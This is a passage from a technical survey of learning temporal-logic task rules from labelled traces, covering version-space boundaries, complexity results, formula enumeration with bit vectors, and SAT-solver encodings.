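If XF XF has no proposition in the middle, both operators must become X together, because X XF means the same as XF XF.

The map between steps shows why these changes are enough. If p is more specific than q, a map sends the positions of q into p. If the map covers every position of p, the two formulas have the same length, so p must either require an extra proposition somewhere or have X where q has XF, as in the first or third change. If the map misses a position between two others, p requires a longer wait, as in the second change. If it misses only positions at the end, p continues beyond q, as in the fourth.

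These frontiers are small. For a path formula with ten operators and three available propositions, the four strengthening changes give at most 56 formulas.

For interval formulas, every strengthening frontier of F A is infinite because it contains all the formulas F(A ∧ X … X A). But a positive trace limits how long a consistent formula can be, and the frontier within that limit takes polynomial time to compute.

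### Walking to a boundary

A learner that has any consistent path formula can reach the specific boundary as follows:

1. Compute the strengthening frontier of the current formula.
2. Test its members on the positive traces. The negative traces need no test, because a more specific formula rejects whatever the current one rejects.
3. Move to any member that passes, and go back to step 1. If none passes, stop.

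The last formula is a most specific consistent formula. If a more specific formula were also consistent, it would entail a member of the frontier. That member would lie between two consistent formulas, so it would be consistent too, and the learner would not have stopped. To reach the general boundary, the learner uses weakening frontiers and tests the negative traces instead.

Suppose the positive trace is {A,B};{A,B} and the negative trace is {A}. The walk might start at XF A, add B to the later step to get XF(A ∧ B), and then add A and B in turn at step one to reach A ∧ B ∧ XF(A ∧ B). It stops there because extending the formula would require a new proposition or a third step, and the positive trace has neither.

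Going back up, the learner can end at B, XF A or XF B, depending on the order in which it drops propositions. Each walk finds one boundary member, and a learner that finds B cannot tell from that walk that the other two exist.

Every walk is short, because Jung and colleagues show that the longest chain of consistent path formulas, each more specific than the last, is polynomial in the size of the sample. The same walk can also find longest or shortest formulas, where length is how deeply X and XF are nested, because strengthening never shortens a path formula and weakening never lengthens one. If the learner starts from a longest consistent formula and strengthens it, it ends at a most specific formula that is also longest.

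The most general formulas can differ in length. In another of their examples, the positive trace is {B,C};{A} and the negative traces are {B}, {C} and {};{A}. The general boundary contains B ∧ C, B ∧ XF A and C ∧ XF A. Only B ∧ C can be checked from the first step alone. Checking that a given formula is a shortest or longest one is harder than checking that it is most general or most specific.

### What the learner can compute

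Finding a first consistent formula can be the hard part. *Reverse Engineering of Temporal Queries Mediated by LTL Ontologies* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for path formulas, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general but takes polynomial time when the number of examples is fixed. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) shows that finding a small consistent formula is also hard for richer sets of operators.

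The table gives Jung and colleagues' complexity results for the main questions about boundaries. The last column is for conjunctions of path formulas that use XF but not X.

| Question | Path formulas | Conjunctions of XF paths |
|---|---|---|
| Is this formula in the specific boundary? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is this formula in the general boundary? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is it the only member of the general boundary? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
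| How many members does the specific boundary have? | #P-complete | one, if any formula fits |
| How many members does the general boundary have? | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Does the general boundary have exactly one member? | US-complete | US-complete |

For path formulas, the learner gets its polynomial-time answers from the frontiers, by checking that the formula fits and that no member of its frontier does. A "no" answer to a coNP-complete question has a short proof, here a rival formula, but as far as anyone knows, finding a rival may take exponential time in the worst case. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, such as the ways to make a logical formula true. US is the class of problems of deciding whether there is exactly one solution. For path formulas, deciding whether the specific boundary has exactly one member is also US-complete.

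A learner can therefore find a boundary member and prove that it is one, but it has no efficient general way to tell whether it has found them all. The proof shows why. Take two pairs of propositions, (a1, b1) and (a2, b2), and the following sample.

| Trace | Label | Effect on a consistent path formula |
|---|---|---|
| {};{a1,b1,a2,b2} | accepted | it has at most one operator and requires nothing at step one |
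| {};{};{a1,b1,a2,b2} | accepted | the operator is XF and not X |
| {};{a1,a2,b2};{b1,a2,b2} | accepted | it does not require both a1 and b1 |
| {};{a1,b1,a2};{a1,b1,b2} | accepted | it does not require both a2 and b2 |
| {};{a2,b2} | rejected | it requires a1 or b1 |
| {};{a1,b1} | rejected | it requires a2 or b2 |

The consistent formulas are XF(a1 ∧ a2), XF(a1 ∧ b2), XF(b1 ∧ a2) and XF(b1 ∧ b2). None entails another, so all four are both most specific and most general. Each represents one way of making two yes-or-no choices, with a for yes and b for no. If the person also rejects {};{b1,b2}, then XF(b1 ∧ b2) is no longer consistent, which leaves the three ways to satisfy "the first or the second". A rejected trace of this kind can encode any clause of a logical formula, so counting the members of either boundary amounts to counting satisfying assignments.

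With 20 pairs and no clauses, 2^20 = 1,048,576 formulas are consistent with the 22 accepted and 20 rejected traces, and all of them are in both boundaries. In Haussler's construction the specific boundary stayed small, but here both boundaries are large.

The example also shows that a learner cannot tell whether only one formula fits by checking that formula and its neighbours. For conjunctions of attributes, it could do so by dropping each attribute in turn from the most specific rule and testing the result. Here, no neighbour of XF(a1 ∧ a2), whether more general or more specific, is consistent with the examples, yet three other formulas fit.

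### When there are only a few examples

The running time depends heavily on the number of examples. For path formulas, Jung and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as the length of the positive traces raised to the power of their number, multiplied by the same expression for the negative traces. The algorithm decides whether any formula fits, constructs a longest or shortest fitting formula, and finds the unique most specific one if it exists.

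The algorithm keeps one pointer in each positive trace and moves all the pointers forward together. At each stop, it records the set of propositions that hold at every pointer. These sets, joined by XF, form a formula that all the positive traces satisfy. For each negative trace, the algorithm tracks the earliest step at which the trace still matches the formula so far, and eliminates the trace when no such step exists.

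One of their samples has the positive traces {A};{C,D};{B} and {A};{C};{B,D} and the negative traces {A};{C}, {A};{D} and {B}. Here is one way to work through it.

| Pointers in the positive traces | Shared propositions | Negative traces that still match |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 and step 1 | A | {A};{C} and {A};{D} |
| step 2 and step 2 | C | {A};{C} |
| step 3 and step 3 | B | none |

The route gives A ∧ XF(C ∧ XF B). Jumping from step one straight to step three gives A ∧ XF B. These are the only two routes whose formulas eliminate all three negative traces. The longer formula entails the shorter one, so the longer formula is the unique most specific formula.

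With two positive and two negative traces of 20 steps each, there are 20^4 = 160,000 combinations of pointer positions. With ten of each, there are 20^20, or about 10^26. The method is therefore practical for a few demonstrations, even long ones, but not for many labeled traces.

The general boundary can be very large even with few examples. The pairs of propositions from Haussler's construction fit into two accepted traces and one rejected trace, if the rejected trace leaves out each pair in turn. Jung and colleagues use such a sample to show that counting most general formulas stays #P-hard with only three traces. They leave open whether a similar result holds for most specific path formulas. For paths with only XF, deciding whether there is exactly one most general formula becomes polynomial when the number of examples is fixed, so with few examples this is much easier than counting the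 most general formulas.

### Conjunctions of paths

Allowing conjunctions especially affects the specific boundary. A person who wants the agent to pick up the key and reach the goal in either order needs the conjunction XF k ∧ XF g. Suppose they accept {};{k};{g} and {};{g};{k} and reject a run in which neither event happens. Among path formulas, only XF k and XF g fit, and each is both most specific and most general. If the class allows conjunctions, XF k ∧ XF g also fits and becomes the only most specific formula, while the general boundary still consists of XF k and XF g.

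The specific boundary also has exactly one member whenever the class allows conjunctions and at least one formula is consistent with the examples, because the conjunction of all the consistent formulas is itself consistent and entails each of them.

The single most specific formula can be huge, though. Jung and colleagues prove that a conjunction of XF paths entails a path only if one of its paths, together with whatever the conjunction requires at step one, already entails it. In the sample with 20 pairs, the most specific formula therefore has 1,048,576 paths, and no equivalent conjunction has fewer.

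The weakening frontier of a conjunction of XF paths can be computed in polynomial time, so checking whether a formula is most general remains easy. But a strengthening frontier can be exponentially large, even with four propositions. Jung and colleagues construct a conjunction q and a family of 2^(n+1) paths such that q entails none of the paths and every trace that satisfies q violates at most one. Adding any of these paths to q gives a more specific formula, which must entail some member of the frontier. No two paths can share a member, because some trace satisfies q and violates that member, and it would then violate both paths. The frontier therefore has at least 2^(n+1) members.

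For this class, checking that a given formula is the most specific one is therefore coNP-complete, whereas the same check for a single path takes polynomial time. This is a disadvantage for a cautious learner, which would naturally follow the most specific formula.

Less is known about conjunctions that may contain both X and XF. X A and X B together entail X(A ∧ B), although neither does alone, so the learner can no longer compare conjunctions path by path. Jung and colleagues give another example with four paths that all start with XF. They do not know whether entailment in this class can be decided in polynomial time, and they have only rough upper bounds for checking whether a formula is most general.

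### Until, always and disjunction

Boundaries exist for any finite class, including classes with U, G and ∨, but it is not known whether they stay small or whether a learner can find neighbouring formulas without slow entailment tests. Jung and colleagues leave until, the ordinary "eventually" and experiments for future work, so they report no running times for their algorithms. A brief search for follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that extends their results to until, always or disjunction, though it may have missed some.

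Their results cover some rules with "always". The negation of a path formula is a prohibition. For example, ¬XF(k ∧ XF g) forbids reaching the goal after the key. A negated formula fits a sample exactly when the original formula fits the sample with its labels swapped, and negation reverses entailment. All the results for path formulas therefore hold for prohibitions, except that the two boundaries are exchanged and the sample must contain at least one rejected trace instead of at least one accepted trace. The results do not cover G(k → F g), which combines a condition with an obligation and is neither a path formula nor the negation of one.

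ten Cate and colleagues give a reason to expect difficulty. The operators of conjunctions of paths, namely X, strict "eventually" and ∧, form one of only six maximal sets for which a finite sample can single out every formula. No set containing U does, and neither does any set that contains a temporal operator and both ∧ and ∨. With those operators and no size limit, there are formulas that the boundaries can never isolate. This does not rule out finite boundaries, but it does mean that they may never meet.

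Restricting formulas to paths may also help with until. Fortin and colleagues (2022) find natural classes of path-shaped formulas, some with until, in which a polynomial number of examples is enough to single out a formula. Ten Cate and colleagues note that the 2022 paper uses a different variant of until from theirs. A sensible next question would be whether such classes also have small frontiers.

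For disjunction, ten Cate and colleagues instead use schematic examples. Each is a pattern that stands for a family of finite traces, and its label applies to all of them. One accepted pattern, "anything, then a step with both k and g, then anything", and one rejected pattern, "any number of steps, none with both k and g", single out F(k ∧ g) among all formulas over k and g. Schematic examples can single out every formula built from strict "eventually", ∧ and ∨, although the construction's upper bound on sample size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The person labeling the examples also has to judge a family of traces, which is much harder than judging one.

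Researchers in process mining, who infer rules from logs of business processes, face the comparison problem when they use Declare, a language of ready-made temporal templates. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) compares sets of templates by rules such as "if a happens first, then a happens".

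## Listing every consistent formula up to a size limit

A learner can list formulas one by one and test each on the labelled traces, without comparing them by entailment. This is list-then-eliminate again, with millions of formulas instead of six. It works as well for until, always and disjunction as for simpler operators, because the learner only has to check whether each formula is true on each trace. The main drawback is memory use, since each extra unit of size multiplies the number of formulas by seven to ten.

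### Building larger formulas from smaller ones

Bottom-up enumeration works through the formulas in order of size. Roy and Huang use it to build a version space. They take the method from *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), where the search stops once it finds one consistent formula. To build a version space, the learner carries on to the size limit:

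1. List the formulas of size 1, which are the propositions and their negations.
2. For each larger size s, put X, F or G in front of every formula of size s − 1. Also join every pair of formulas whose sizes add up to s − 1 with U, ∧, ∨ or →.
3. Evaluate each new formula on the labelled traces, and add it to the version space if it agrees with every label.

With the propositions k and g, size 1 gives four formulas. Size 2 gives twelve, among them F k. Size 3 gives 36 formulas that begin with X, F or G and 64 that join two smaller ones, including ¬g U k. If N(s) is the number of formulas of size s, then

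N(s) = 3N(s−1) + 4[N(1)N(s−2) + N(2)N(s−3) + … + N(s−2)N(1)].

This gives 4, 12, 100, 684 and 5,828 formulas for sizes 1 to 5, a total of 6,628. With ten propositions instead of two, the total is 360,820.

### Truth values as bits

To evaluate F(k ∧ F g), the learner needs to know where F g is true, which it already worked out when it built F g. It can reuse that result by storing a row of bits for each formula and trace, with a 1 at each step where the formula is true and a 0 where it is false. Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, compute the row of a larger formula from the rows of its parts with a few machine instructions. Their learner runs on a graphics processor, a chip that performs many simple operations in parallel.

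The connectives ¬, ∧ and ∨ act on each bit separately. X moves the row one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end. Here are the rows for the parts of F(k ∧ F g) on the trace {};{k};{};{};{g};{};{};{}.

| Formula | Bits for steps 1 to 8 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| k | 01000000 | the trace |
| g | 00001000 | the trace |
| F g | 11111000 | the row for g |
| k ∧ F g | 01000000 | the rows for k and F g |
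| F(k ∧ F g) | 11000000 | the row for k ∧ F g |

To get the row for F g, the learner copies each 1 in the row for g to every place on its left. It first combines the row for g with a copy of itself moved one place left, which gives 00011000. It then combines that result with a copy of itself moved two places, which gives 01111000, and combines the new result with a copy moved four places, which gives 11111000. Because the distance doubles each time, a trace of 64 steps takes six moves instead of 63. The learner needs no separate method for G φ, since it means ¬F ¬φ.

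For φ U ψ, the learner updates two rows in each round. One row marks the steps from which ψ occurs within n steps, with φ true until then. The other marks the steps from which φ stays true for n steps. Each round doubles n by combining two adjacent stretches, since φ can hold throughout the first and ψ can occur in the second. Valizadeh and colleagues point out that earlier learners checked the steps one at a time, and that two of them took time proportional to the square of the trace length for U.

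The first bit of each row is the formula's value on the whole trace, so the first bits alone show whether the formula is consistent. The learner needs the other bits to build larger formulas. On the trace {};{k}, for example, k and g are both false at step one, but F k is true there and F g is false.

### Keeping formulas that do not fit

The learner must also store inconsistent formulas, because they can be parts of consistent ones. In the key-and-goal example, F g is inconsistent because it accepts the trace {g}, which should be rejected. But a learner that discarded F g could not build F k ∧ F g or F(k ∧ F g), which both fit the examples. Roy and Huang therefore store every formula below the size limit, consistent or not. Formulas at the limit will not be used to build larger ones, so only the consistent ones need to be stored.

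Many of the formulas are different ways of writing the same condition. Roy and Huang's learner skips some of these duplicates by their form alone:

- It skips FF φ and GG φ, which mean the same as F φ and G φ.
- It skips G φ ∧ G ψ, X φ ∧ X ψ, F φ ∨ F ψ, X φ ∨ X ψ and X φ U X ψ. In each case, a smaller formula uses the temporal operator once, such as G(φ ∧ ψ) for G φ ∧ G ψ.
- It skips formulas that join two identical parts, or a proposition and its own negation, such as k ∧ ¬k.

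The first two rules rely on equivalences that hold on every finite trace, so they remove duplicate ways of writing a condition but never the condition itself. They miss some duplicates, such as XF g and FX g, which both mean that the agent reaches the goal after step one but match neither rule. When Roy and Huang's learner compared its current answer with all the other consistent formulas, it found an average of 12 to 20 equivalent ones per run, even after the rules had removed the obvious cases.

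### One formula per bit pattern

The fastest learners prune far more. They discard a new formula if it has the same bits as a stored one at every step of every labelled trace. Researchers in program synthesis call two such formulas observationally equivalent. The formulas need not be logically equivalent, because they may disagree on traces outside the sample.

This pruning is safe if the aim is to return one smallest formula. A larger formula's bits depend only on the bits of its parts, so replacing a part with the stored formula that has the same bits leaves the larger formula's bits unchanged. The replacement also doesn't make the formula larger, because the learner works in order of size and the stored formula came first. So whenever a consistent formula exists, the learner finds one at least as small.

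This pruning does not preserve the version space. In the key-and-goal example, the positive trace has two steps and the negative trace has one, so each formula has three bits, one per step.

| Formula | Bits on {k};{g} | Bit on {g} | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F k | 10 | 0 | yes |
| ¬g U k | 10 | 0 | yes |
| F k ∧ F g | 10 | 0 | yes |
| F(k ∧ F g) | 10 | 0 | yes |
| F g | 11 | 1 | no |
| G(k → F g) | 11 | 1 | no |

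A learner that goes through these six formulas in order of size and keeps one per pattern will keep F k and F g. It discards the other three consistent formulas, including F(k ∧ F g), which the person probably meant.

The loss is greater when the class is all 6,628 formulas up to size 5. From step two, {k};{g} is {g}, which is also the negative trace, so every formula has the same bit in both places and only four patterns are possible. A learner that keeps one formula per pattern stores at most four. There are 1,802 consistent formulas, counting duplicates such as FF k separately, and they all have the same pattern. The learner would keep only one of them, the proposition k, which has size 1.

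Suppose the person also rejects {k}. A learner with the full version space of the six-formula class evaluates its four formulas on this one trace, removes F k and ¬g U k, and keeps F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g). A learner that kept only F k has no formula left and must enumerate again with three traces. In the larger class, the learner that kept k would also have to start again and would next return X g, which requires the agent to reach the goal at exactly step two.

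### Merging formulas without losing the set

The learner can merge formulas to save storage and still recover the whole set if it records every way of building each pattern. For the key-and-goal sample, one entry would be that putting F in front of any formula with pattern 10, 0 gives the same pattern. Another would be that X turns 11, 1 into 10, 0. With only four patterns, the complete record up to size 5 is short, and it is enough to count the 1,802 consistent formulas without listing them. A larger sample has more patterns and a longer record. A new trace also splits the patterns, so the learner has to rebuild the record.

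The learner can also evaluate the formulas on some unlabelled traces. The trace {g};{k} separates all four consistent formulas of the small class, giving the bits 11 for F k, 10 for F k ∧ F g, 00 for F(k ∧ F g) and 01 for ¬g U k. If the learner adds this trace before it merges, it keeps all four.

Merged formulas agree on every trace the learner used to compare them, so the learner can judge or ask about any of those traces as if it had kept every formula. It may miss disagreements between merged formulas on other traces. Adding traces to the comparison makes this less likely, but it also uses more memory and leaves fewer formulas to merge.

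### What two fast learners discard

Valizadeh and colleagues' learner keeps one formula per bit pattern and stops at the first consistent formula. It handles up to 64 traces of up to 63 steps at a time, so a pattern can have 4,032 bits, and storing and comparing millions of these would take too much memory. The learner therefore uses a hash function to shorten any pattern of more than 126 bits to 126. Two different patterns occasionally shorten to the same 126 bits, and the learner then discards the later formula as a repeat even though its pattern is new.

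This hardly affects the size of the answer. On samples with 20 to 32 positive and as many negative traces, hashing made the answers at most 0.4% larger on average than the smallest possible formula. These averages exclude the runs in which the learner ran out of memory, about a third of the total or more. In another test, Valizadeh and colleagues erased bits from the shortened patterns. The learner almost always found a smallest formula until only about 60 to 75 of the 126 bits were left, and almost always failed below that. The researchers leave the reason open, but a likely one is that the same answer can be built in many ways, so losing some of its possible parts seldom matters. In a version space, though, any wrongly discarded formula could be the one the person meant.

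Samples with more than 64 traces are too large for one search, so the learner splits them, finds a formula for each part and joins the formulas with ∧ and ∨. The result fits the whole sample but may be larger than necessary.

Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, describe Bolt, a learner for ordinary processors that is built for speed. It uses the same enumeration up to size 8, again with one formula per pattern. If it has found no consistent formula by then, it stops adding temporal operators and only combines the stored formulas with ∧ and ∨. Three further reductions then take place:

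- Only the first bit for each trace matters now, so Bolt merges formulas that agree on those bits. Over 780 tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by an average factor of 3.54, though the factor ranged from 1.09 to 48.
- Bolt drops a formula if another one of the same or smaller size is right on all the same traces, and possibly on more. In the key-and-goal example, F k makes F g unnecessary, because both have size 2, F g is right only on the positive trace and F k is right on both. Bolt looks for such replacements only among the most accurate formulas of each size, since comparing every pair would take too long.
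- As it combines formulas, it keeps only the 100 most accurate of each size.

Each reduction removes formulas that could belong to the version space or be part of one that does. For example, a learner that has discarded F g cannot build F(k ∧ F g). Bathie and colleagues point out that in Bolt, two formulas are less likely to share a bit pattern when the traces are longer or more numerous. Pruning then removes fewer formulas, so the store comes closer to the full list in content and in the resources it requires.

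### How fast the full list grows

Roy and Huang measured the computing resources needed to produce the full list for rules over three propositions. In each run, they set the size limit one above the size of the intended rule, and in most runs they allowed temporal operators to be nested at most two deep. The last row of the table is a single run with a higher limit, and the other rows are averages.

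| Size limit | Formulas generated | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.01 s | 281 MB |
| 6 | 56,000 | 0.1 s | 290 MB |
| 7 | 536,000 | 1.1 s | 350 MB |
| 8 | 3.9 million | 7.9 s | 702 MB |
| 9 | 31.4 million | 70 s | 3.4 GB |

The program takes about 280 MB even when the list is tiny. For a limit of 6, the formula for N(s) gives 160,872 formulas over three propositions, so the cap on nesting and the rewriting rules cut the list to about a third, but they do not change how fast it grows. From a limit of 8 to a limit of 9, the number of formulas and the time both rise roughly eightfold or more. If memory grew at the same rate again, a limit of 10 would need about 25 GB, more than the 24 GB on the computer used in the experiments. Encoding the search for a satisfiability solver saves memory, but was slower at every size Roy and Huang tested.

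These limits are small for practical rules. The delivery rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) has size 7. Joining it with ∧ to a second requirement of the same size would make a rule of size 15, which is far too large to list every consistent formula up to that size. The learner would have to learn the two requirements separately, but a label on a whole run does not show which requirement the run violated.

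The learner enumerates the formulas up to the size limit only once. After each new label, it evaluates the remaining formulas on the new trace and removes from the list those that give the wrong verdict. This step takes less computation as the list shrinks. To consider larger formulas, for example when none are left, the learner can raise the limit and generate only the new sizes from the stored smaller formulas, including the inconsistent ones. It then checks each new formula against all the labels so far. Once the limit will not be raised again, the learner can discard the inconsistent formulas.

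### Mining with templates

Researchers in software engineering often limit the list by fixing the form of the formulas instead of their size. Their tools read logs of program runs and look for rules the program seems to follow. Bathie and colleagues mention two early tools, Perracotta and Javert, that look for events following simple patterns. In one pattern, a and b strictly alternate, as when a program locks and unlocks a file. In another, a comes first, then any number of b's, then c, as when a program opens a file, reads from it and closes it. Texada, from 2015, was the first to support all LTLf formulas. The user supplies a template with placeholders, such as G(x → F y), and Texada lists every way to fill the placeholders with events from the log so that the formula is true on the traces.

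For a fixed template, the number of candidates depends on the number of events and placeholders. With 100 events, G(x → F y) has 9,900 instances in which x and y are different events. The tool doesn't have to store inconsistent subformulas, because the template supplies the structure.

The result is a version space too. Its hypothesis class is all instances of the template, and the sample usually contains only positive traces, because logs record what a program did. Suppose a miner has the single trace {k};{g} and the templates F(x ∧ F y), ¬y U x and G(x → F y). Each template has two instances in which x and y are different propositions. The miner reports F(k ∧ F g), ¬g U k and G(k → F g), and rejects the three instances with k and g exchanged.

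A developer usually reads such a list as a set of facts that are all true, whereas a learner of task rules treats the formulas as alternatives, one of which is the intended rule. For example, the run {k};{g};{k} violates G(k → F g) but satisfies the other two formulas. A developer would see a broken rule, while a learner would see that the formulas disagree about the run and that a label for it could settle the disagreement.

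The template must also be able to express the intended rule. A user who supplies G(x → F y) for the delivery robot will learn that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. No instance of this template forbids a second pickup before the delivery, so the miner cannot find the full rule from any number of runs.

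## Encoding the consistent formulas for a satisfiability solver

Storing every formula up to a size limit soon takes gigabytes as the limit grows. A learner can instead write down the conditions that a consistent formula must meet and leave the search to a satisfiability solver. The solver takes a propositional formula, which joins true-or-false variables with ¬, ∧ and ∨, and either returns an assignment that makes it true or proves none exists. The problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

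Neider and Gavran applied this approach to temporal formulas. The variables in their encoding describe an unknown temporal formula of a given size, and every satisfying assignment decodes to a formula that fits the sample. One propositional formula therefore represents all the consistent formulas of that size. The disjunction of the encodings for all sizes up to a limit is a single formula that represents the whole version space.

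### Variables and constraints

The encoding for size s describes a syntax tree whose nodes are numbered 1 to s. The root is node s, and every child has a smaller number than its parent, which rules out cycles.

| Variable | True when |
|---|---|
| x(i,λ) | node i has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator |
| l(i,j) | node j is the left child of node i, or its only child |
| r(i,j) | node j is the right child of node i |
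| y(i,t) | the subformula at node i is true at step t of the trace |

Each trace in the sample has its own set of y variables. Three groups of constraints connect the variables:

- **Structure.** Every node has exactly one label. Every node except node 1 has exactly one left child and one right child, and the learner ignores any child that the label does not need. Node 1 is a proposition.
- **Truth.** The value of each node at each step follows from the values of its children. If node i has the label ∧ and the children j and m, for example, then y(i,t) ↔ y(j,t) ∧ y(m,t) at every step t. If it has the label X and the child j, then y(i,t) ↔ y(j,t+1), except at the last step, where y(i,t) is false.
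- **Sample.** The root is true at step one of every positive trace and false at step one of every negative trace.

Neider and Gavran state the truth constraints for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, where X at the end of the loop refers back to its beginning. The finite-trace version given here is simpler and similar to the one Roy and Huang use.

The encoding is small compared with the set it describes. For formulas of size 8 over three propositions and ten traces of six steps each, it has 624 variables, while Roy and Huang's enumerator generated 3.9 million formulas on average at that size limit. The encoding grows with the length of the sample because every node needs a variable for every step. Neider and Gavran's solver often ran out of time once the traces had more than about 2,000 steps in total.

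### The constraints for F k

The formula F k has two nodes. Node 1 has the label k, node 2 has the label F, and node 1 is the child of node 2, so x(1,k), x(2,F) and l(2,1) are true. On the positive trace {k};{g}, the main constraints are as follows.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(1,k) → y(1,1) ∧ ¬y(1,2) | k holds at step one and not at step two |
| x(2,F) ∧ l(2,1) → (y(2,1) ↔ y(1,1) ∨ y(1,2)) | F k is true at step one exactly if k holds at step one or step two |
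| x(2,F) ∧ l(2,1) → (y(2,2) ↔ y(1,2)) | F k is true at step two exactly if k holds at step two |
| y(2,1) | the whole formula is true on the trace |

These constraints force both k and F k to be true at the first step and false at the second. An enumerator would compute the same bits.

The negative trace {g} has one step. With z as its truth variables, the constraints are x(1,k) → ¬z(1,1), x(2,F) ∧ l(2,1) → (z(2,1) ↔ z(1,1)), and ¬z(2,1). F k satisfies them all. If the solver labels node 1 with g instead, z(1,1) must be true because g holds in {g}. Then z(2,1) must also be true, which contradicts ¬z(2,1), so no satisfying assignment decodes to F g.

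### Collecting every smallest formula

A learner can use the encoding to find all the consistent formulas of the smallest size:

1. Build the encoding for size 1, then size 2 and so on, and stop at the first size for which the solver finds a satisfying assignment.
2. Decode the assignment and record the formula.
3. Add a blocking clause, which excludes the assignment just found, and run the solver again at the same size.
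4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no satisfying assignment is left.

For F k, the blocking clause is ¬x(1,k) ∨ ¬x(2,F) ∨ ¬l(2,1), which requires at least one of the three choices to change. The clause can omit the truth variables because the structure of the formula determines their values.

In the key-and-goal example, the learner adds constraints that allow only the six formulas of the class. None of them has size 1, so the search moves to size 2 and finds F k. With F k blocked, the only other candidate of size 2 is F g, which does not fit, so the set of smallest formulas is {F k}. Without the restriction to six formulas, the search would stop at size 1, where it would find k and ¬g. Neider and Gavran count the negation sign as a separate node, so k is the only smallest formula by their measure.

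Seeing several formulas can help a user even when the learner could have stopped at one. Zhang and colleagues tested their learner ATLAS on a model of a voting machine that corrupt officials had exploited. In the rejected run, a voter leaves the booth before confirming the vote, and an official enters, goes back and selects another candidate. The researchers had ATLAS list solutions in order of size, allowing only formulas that begin with G and contain no other temporal operator. One solution was G(selectCandidate → voterInBooth), which is close to the main safety property that experts had written for the machine. Another was G(officialInBooth → enterPwd), which captures the stricter requirement that the official not enter the booth after the voter has typed the password.

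### What the smallest formulas leave out

The set of smallest consistent formulas includes every formula tied for the smallest size but no larger ones, so it can miss the intended formula. In the key-and-goal example, it misses F(k ∧ F g).

The set of smallest formulas may also leave out formulas that lie between its members. Suppose k is the only proposition, and a person accepts {};{k} and rejects {}. Neither k nor ¬k fits. The smallest consistent formulas are X k, which requires the key at step two, and F k, which requires it at some step. The formula k ∨ X k, which requires the key at step one or step two, also fits. It lies between the other two, since X k entails it and it entails F k, but it has size 4, so it isn't in the set. The representation theorem therefore isn't guaranteed to hold if a learner treats the smallest formulas as a small version space.

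The encoding still covers the larger formulas. If the person in the key-and-goal example now rejects {k}, which rules out F k, the learner adds truth variables and constraints for this trace and continues the search. At size 5, the solver finds the two remaining formulas, F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g).

### Several assignments for one formula

A blocking clause excludes an assignment, but several assignments can decode to the same formula, and several formulas can express the same condition. The learner has to find and exclude each of these assignments separately.

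Node numbers are one source of duplicates. In F k ∧ F g, the root must be node 5, but the other four nodes can have any numbers that put k before F k and g before F g, so there are six numberings. Blocking one still allows the other five. In general, the number of numberings for a formula of size s is s! divided by the product of its subtree sizes, which here is 120 / (5 × 2 × 2) = 6. A formula of size 15 in which every operator joins two equally large parts has almost 22 million.

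Neider and Gavran's constraints give every node after the first a right child, even a node labeled F, which uses only its left child. The solver can choose the unused child freely, so F k ∧ F g has 48 satisfying assignments instead of six. A blocking clause that leaves out the variables for unused children excludes all the variants with the same numbering at once.

Neider and Gavran also let two nodes share a child, so k ∧ X k needs only one node for k. The encoding doesn't require sharing, so the same formula appears at size 3 with one copy of k and again at size 4 with two. Sharing can also make a longer formula count as smaller. Zhang and colleagues point out that F G p ∨ F G p has four nodes, one fewer than the shorter F p ∨ F G p.

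Roy and Huang's encoding removes several of these duplicates. It gives each operator exactly as many children as it needs and each node except the root exactly one parent. This excludes ignored children and shared subformulas, so a formula's size equals the number of nodes in its tree. The encoding still allows all the numberings of the nodes.

Equivalent formulas are harder to exclude. The clause that blocks F k ∧ F g does not block F g ∧ F k, and blocking XF g leaves FX g. Syntactic constraints can remove some of these rewritings. ATLAS, for example, can restrict negation to propositions, which excludes ¬G k and keeps F ¬k. Such constraints cannot remove every rewriting, because two formulas that look quite different can agree on all traces.

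### Formula skeletons

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, designed an encoding for finite traces that tracks requirements instead of truth values. They build formulas from skeletons, one for each operator. A skeleton has a slot for each operand and a rule for what must hold now and at the next step. The skeleton for F φ requires φ now or F φ at the next step. The skeleton for φ U ψ requires ψ now, or both φ now and φ U ψ at the next step. Together, the skeletons form an alternating automaton, a machine that can follow several requirements through a trace at once. The solver chooses each skeleton's operator and the skeletons that fill its slots, and the learner reads the formula from these choices.

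In this encoding the root is skeleton 1. Let run(t,i) mean that the subformula at skeleton i must hold at step t. For F k, skeleton 1 is F and skeleton 2 is k. On {k};{g}, the constraints are:

- run(1,1), because the formula must accept the trace.
- run(1,1) → run(1,2) ∨ run(2,1), so k must hold at step one or F k at step two.
- run(2,1) → run(2,2), because at the last step F k can only be true if k holds there.
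- ¬run(2,2), because k does not hold at step two.

The last two constraints rule out run(2,1), so run(1,2) must be true, and k does hold at step one. For a negative trace, the constraints follow the negation of the formula. The negation of F k is G ¬k, which is true on {g}, so F k correctly rejects that trace.

Camacho and McIlraith point out that an all-SAT solver, which lists every satisfying assignment, would return every consistent formula of bounded size. Because the skeleton encoding's constraints run in only one direction, one formula can have several satisfying assignments. On the trace {k};{k}, for example, the solver can meet the requirement F k at step one or postpone it to step two. The learner should therefore compare only the parts of an assignment that describe the formula's structure.

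Skeleton numbering allows fewer duplicates than Roy and Huang's rule. It requires a left operand to have a smaller number than the right operand, so F k ∧ F g has three numberings instead of six. A stricter rule, such as numbering the nodes from left to right and from the top down along each branch, would leave one, but equivalent formulas would remain.

### Time and memory compared

Roy and Huang built a learner that can use either the full list of formulas or the satisfiability encoding, with everything else unchanged. It keeps one formula as its current hypothesis and compares it with the other consistent formulas. If another formula disagrees with the hypothesis on some trace, the learner requests that trace's label. If the two are equivalent, it discards the other formula, which in the encoding means adding a blocking clause. The learner stops only when it has found every remaining formula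 equivalent to the hypothesis.

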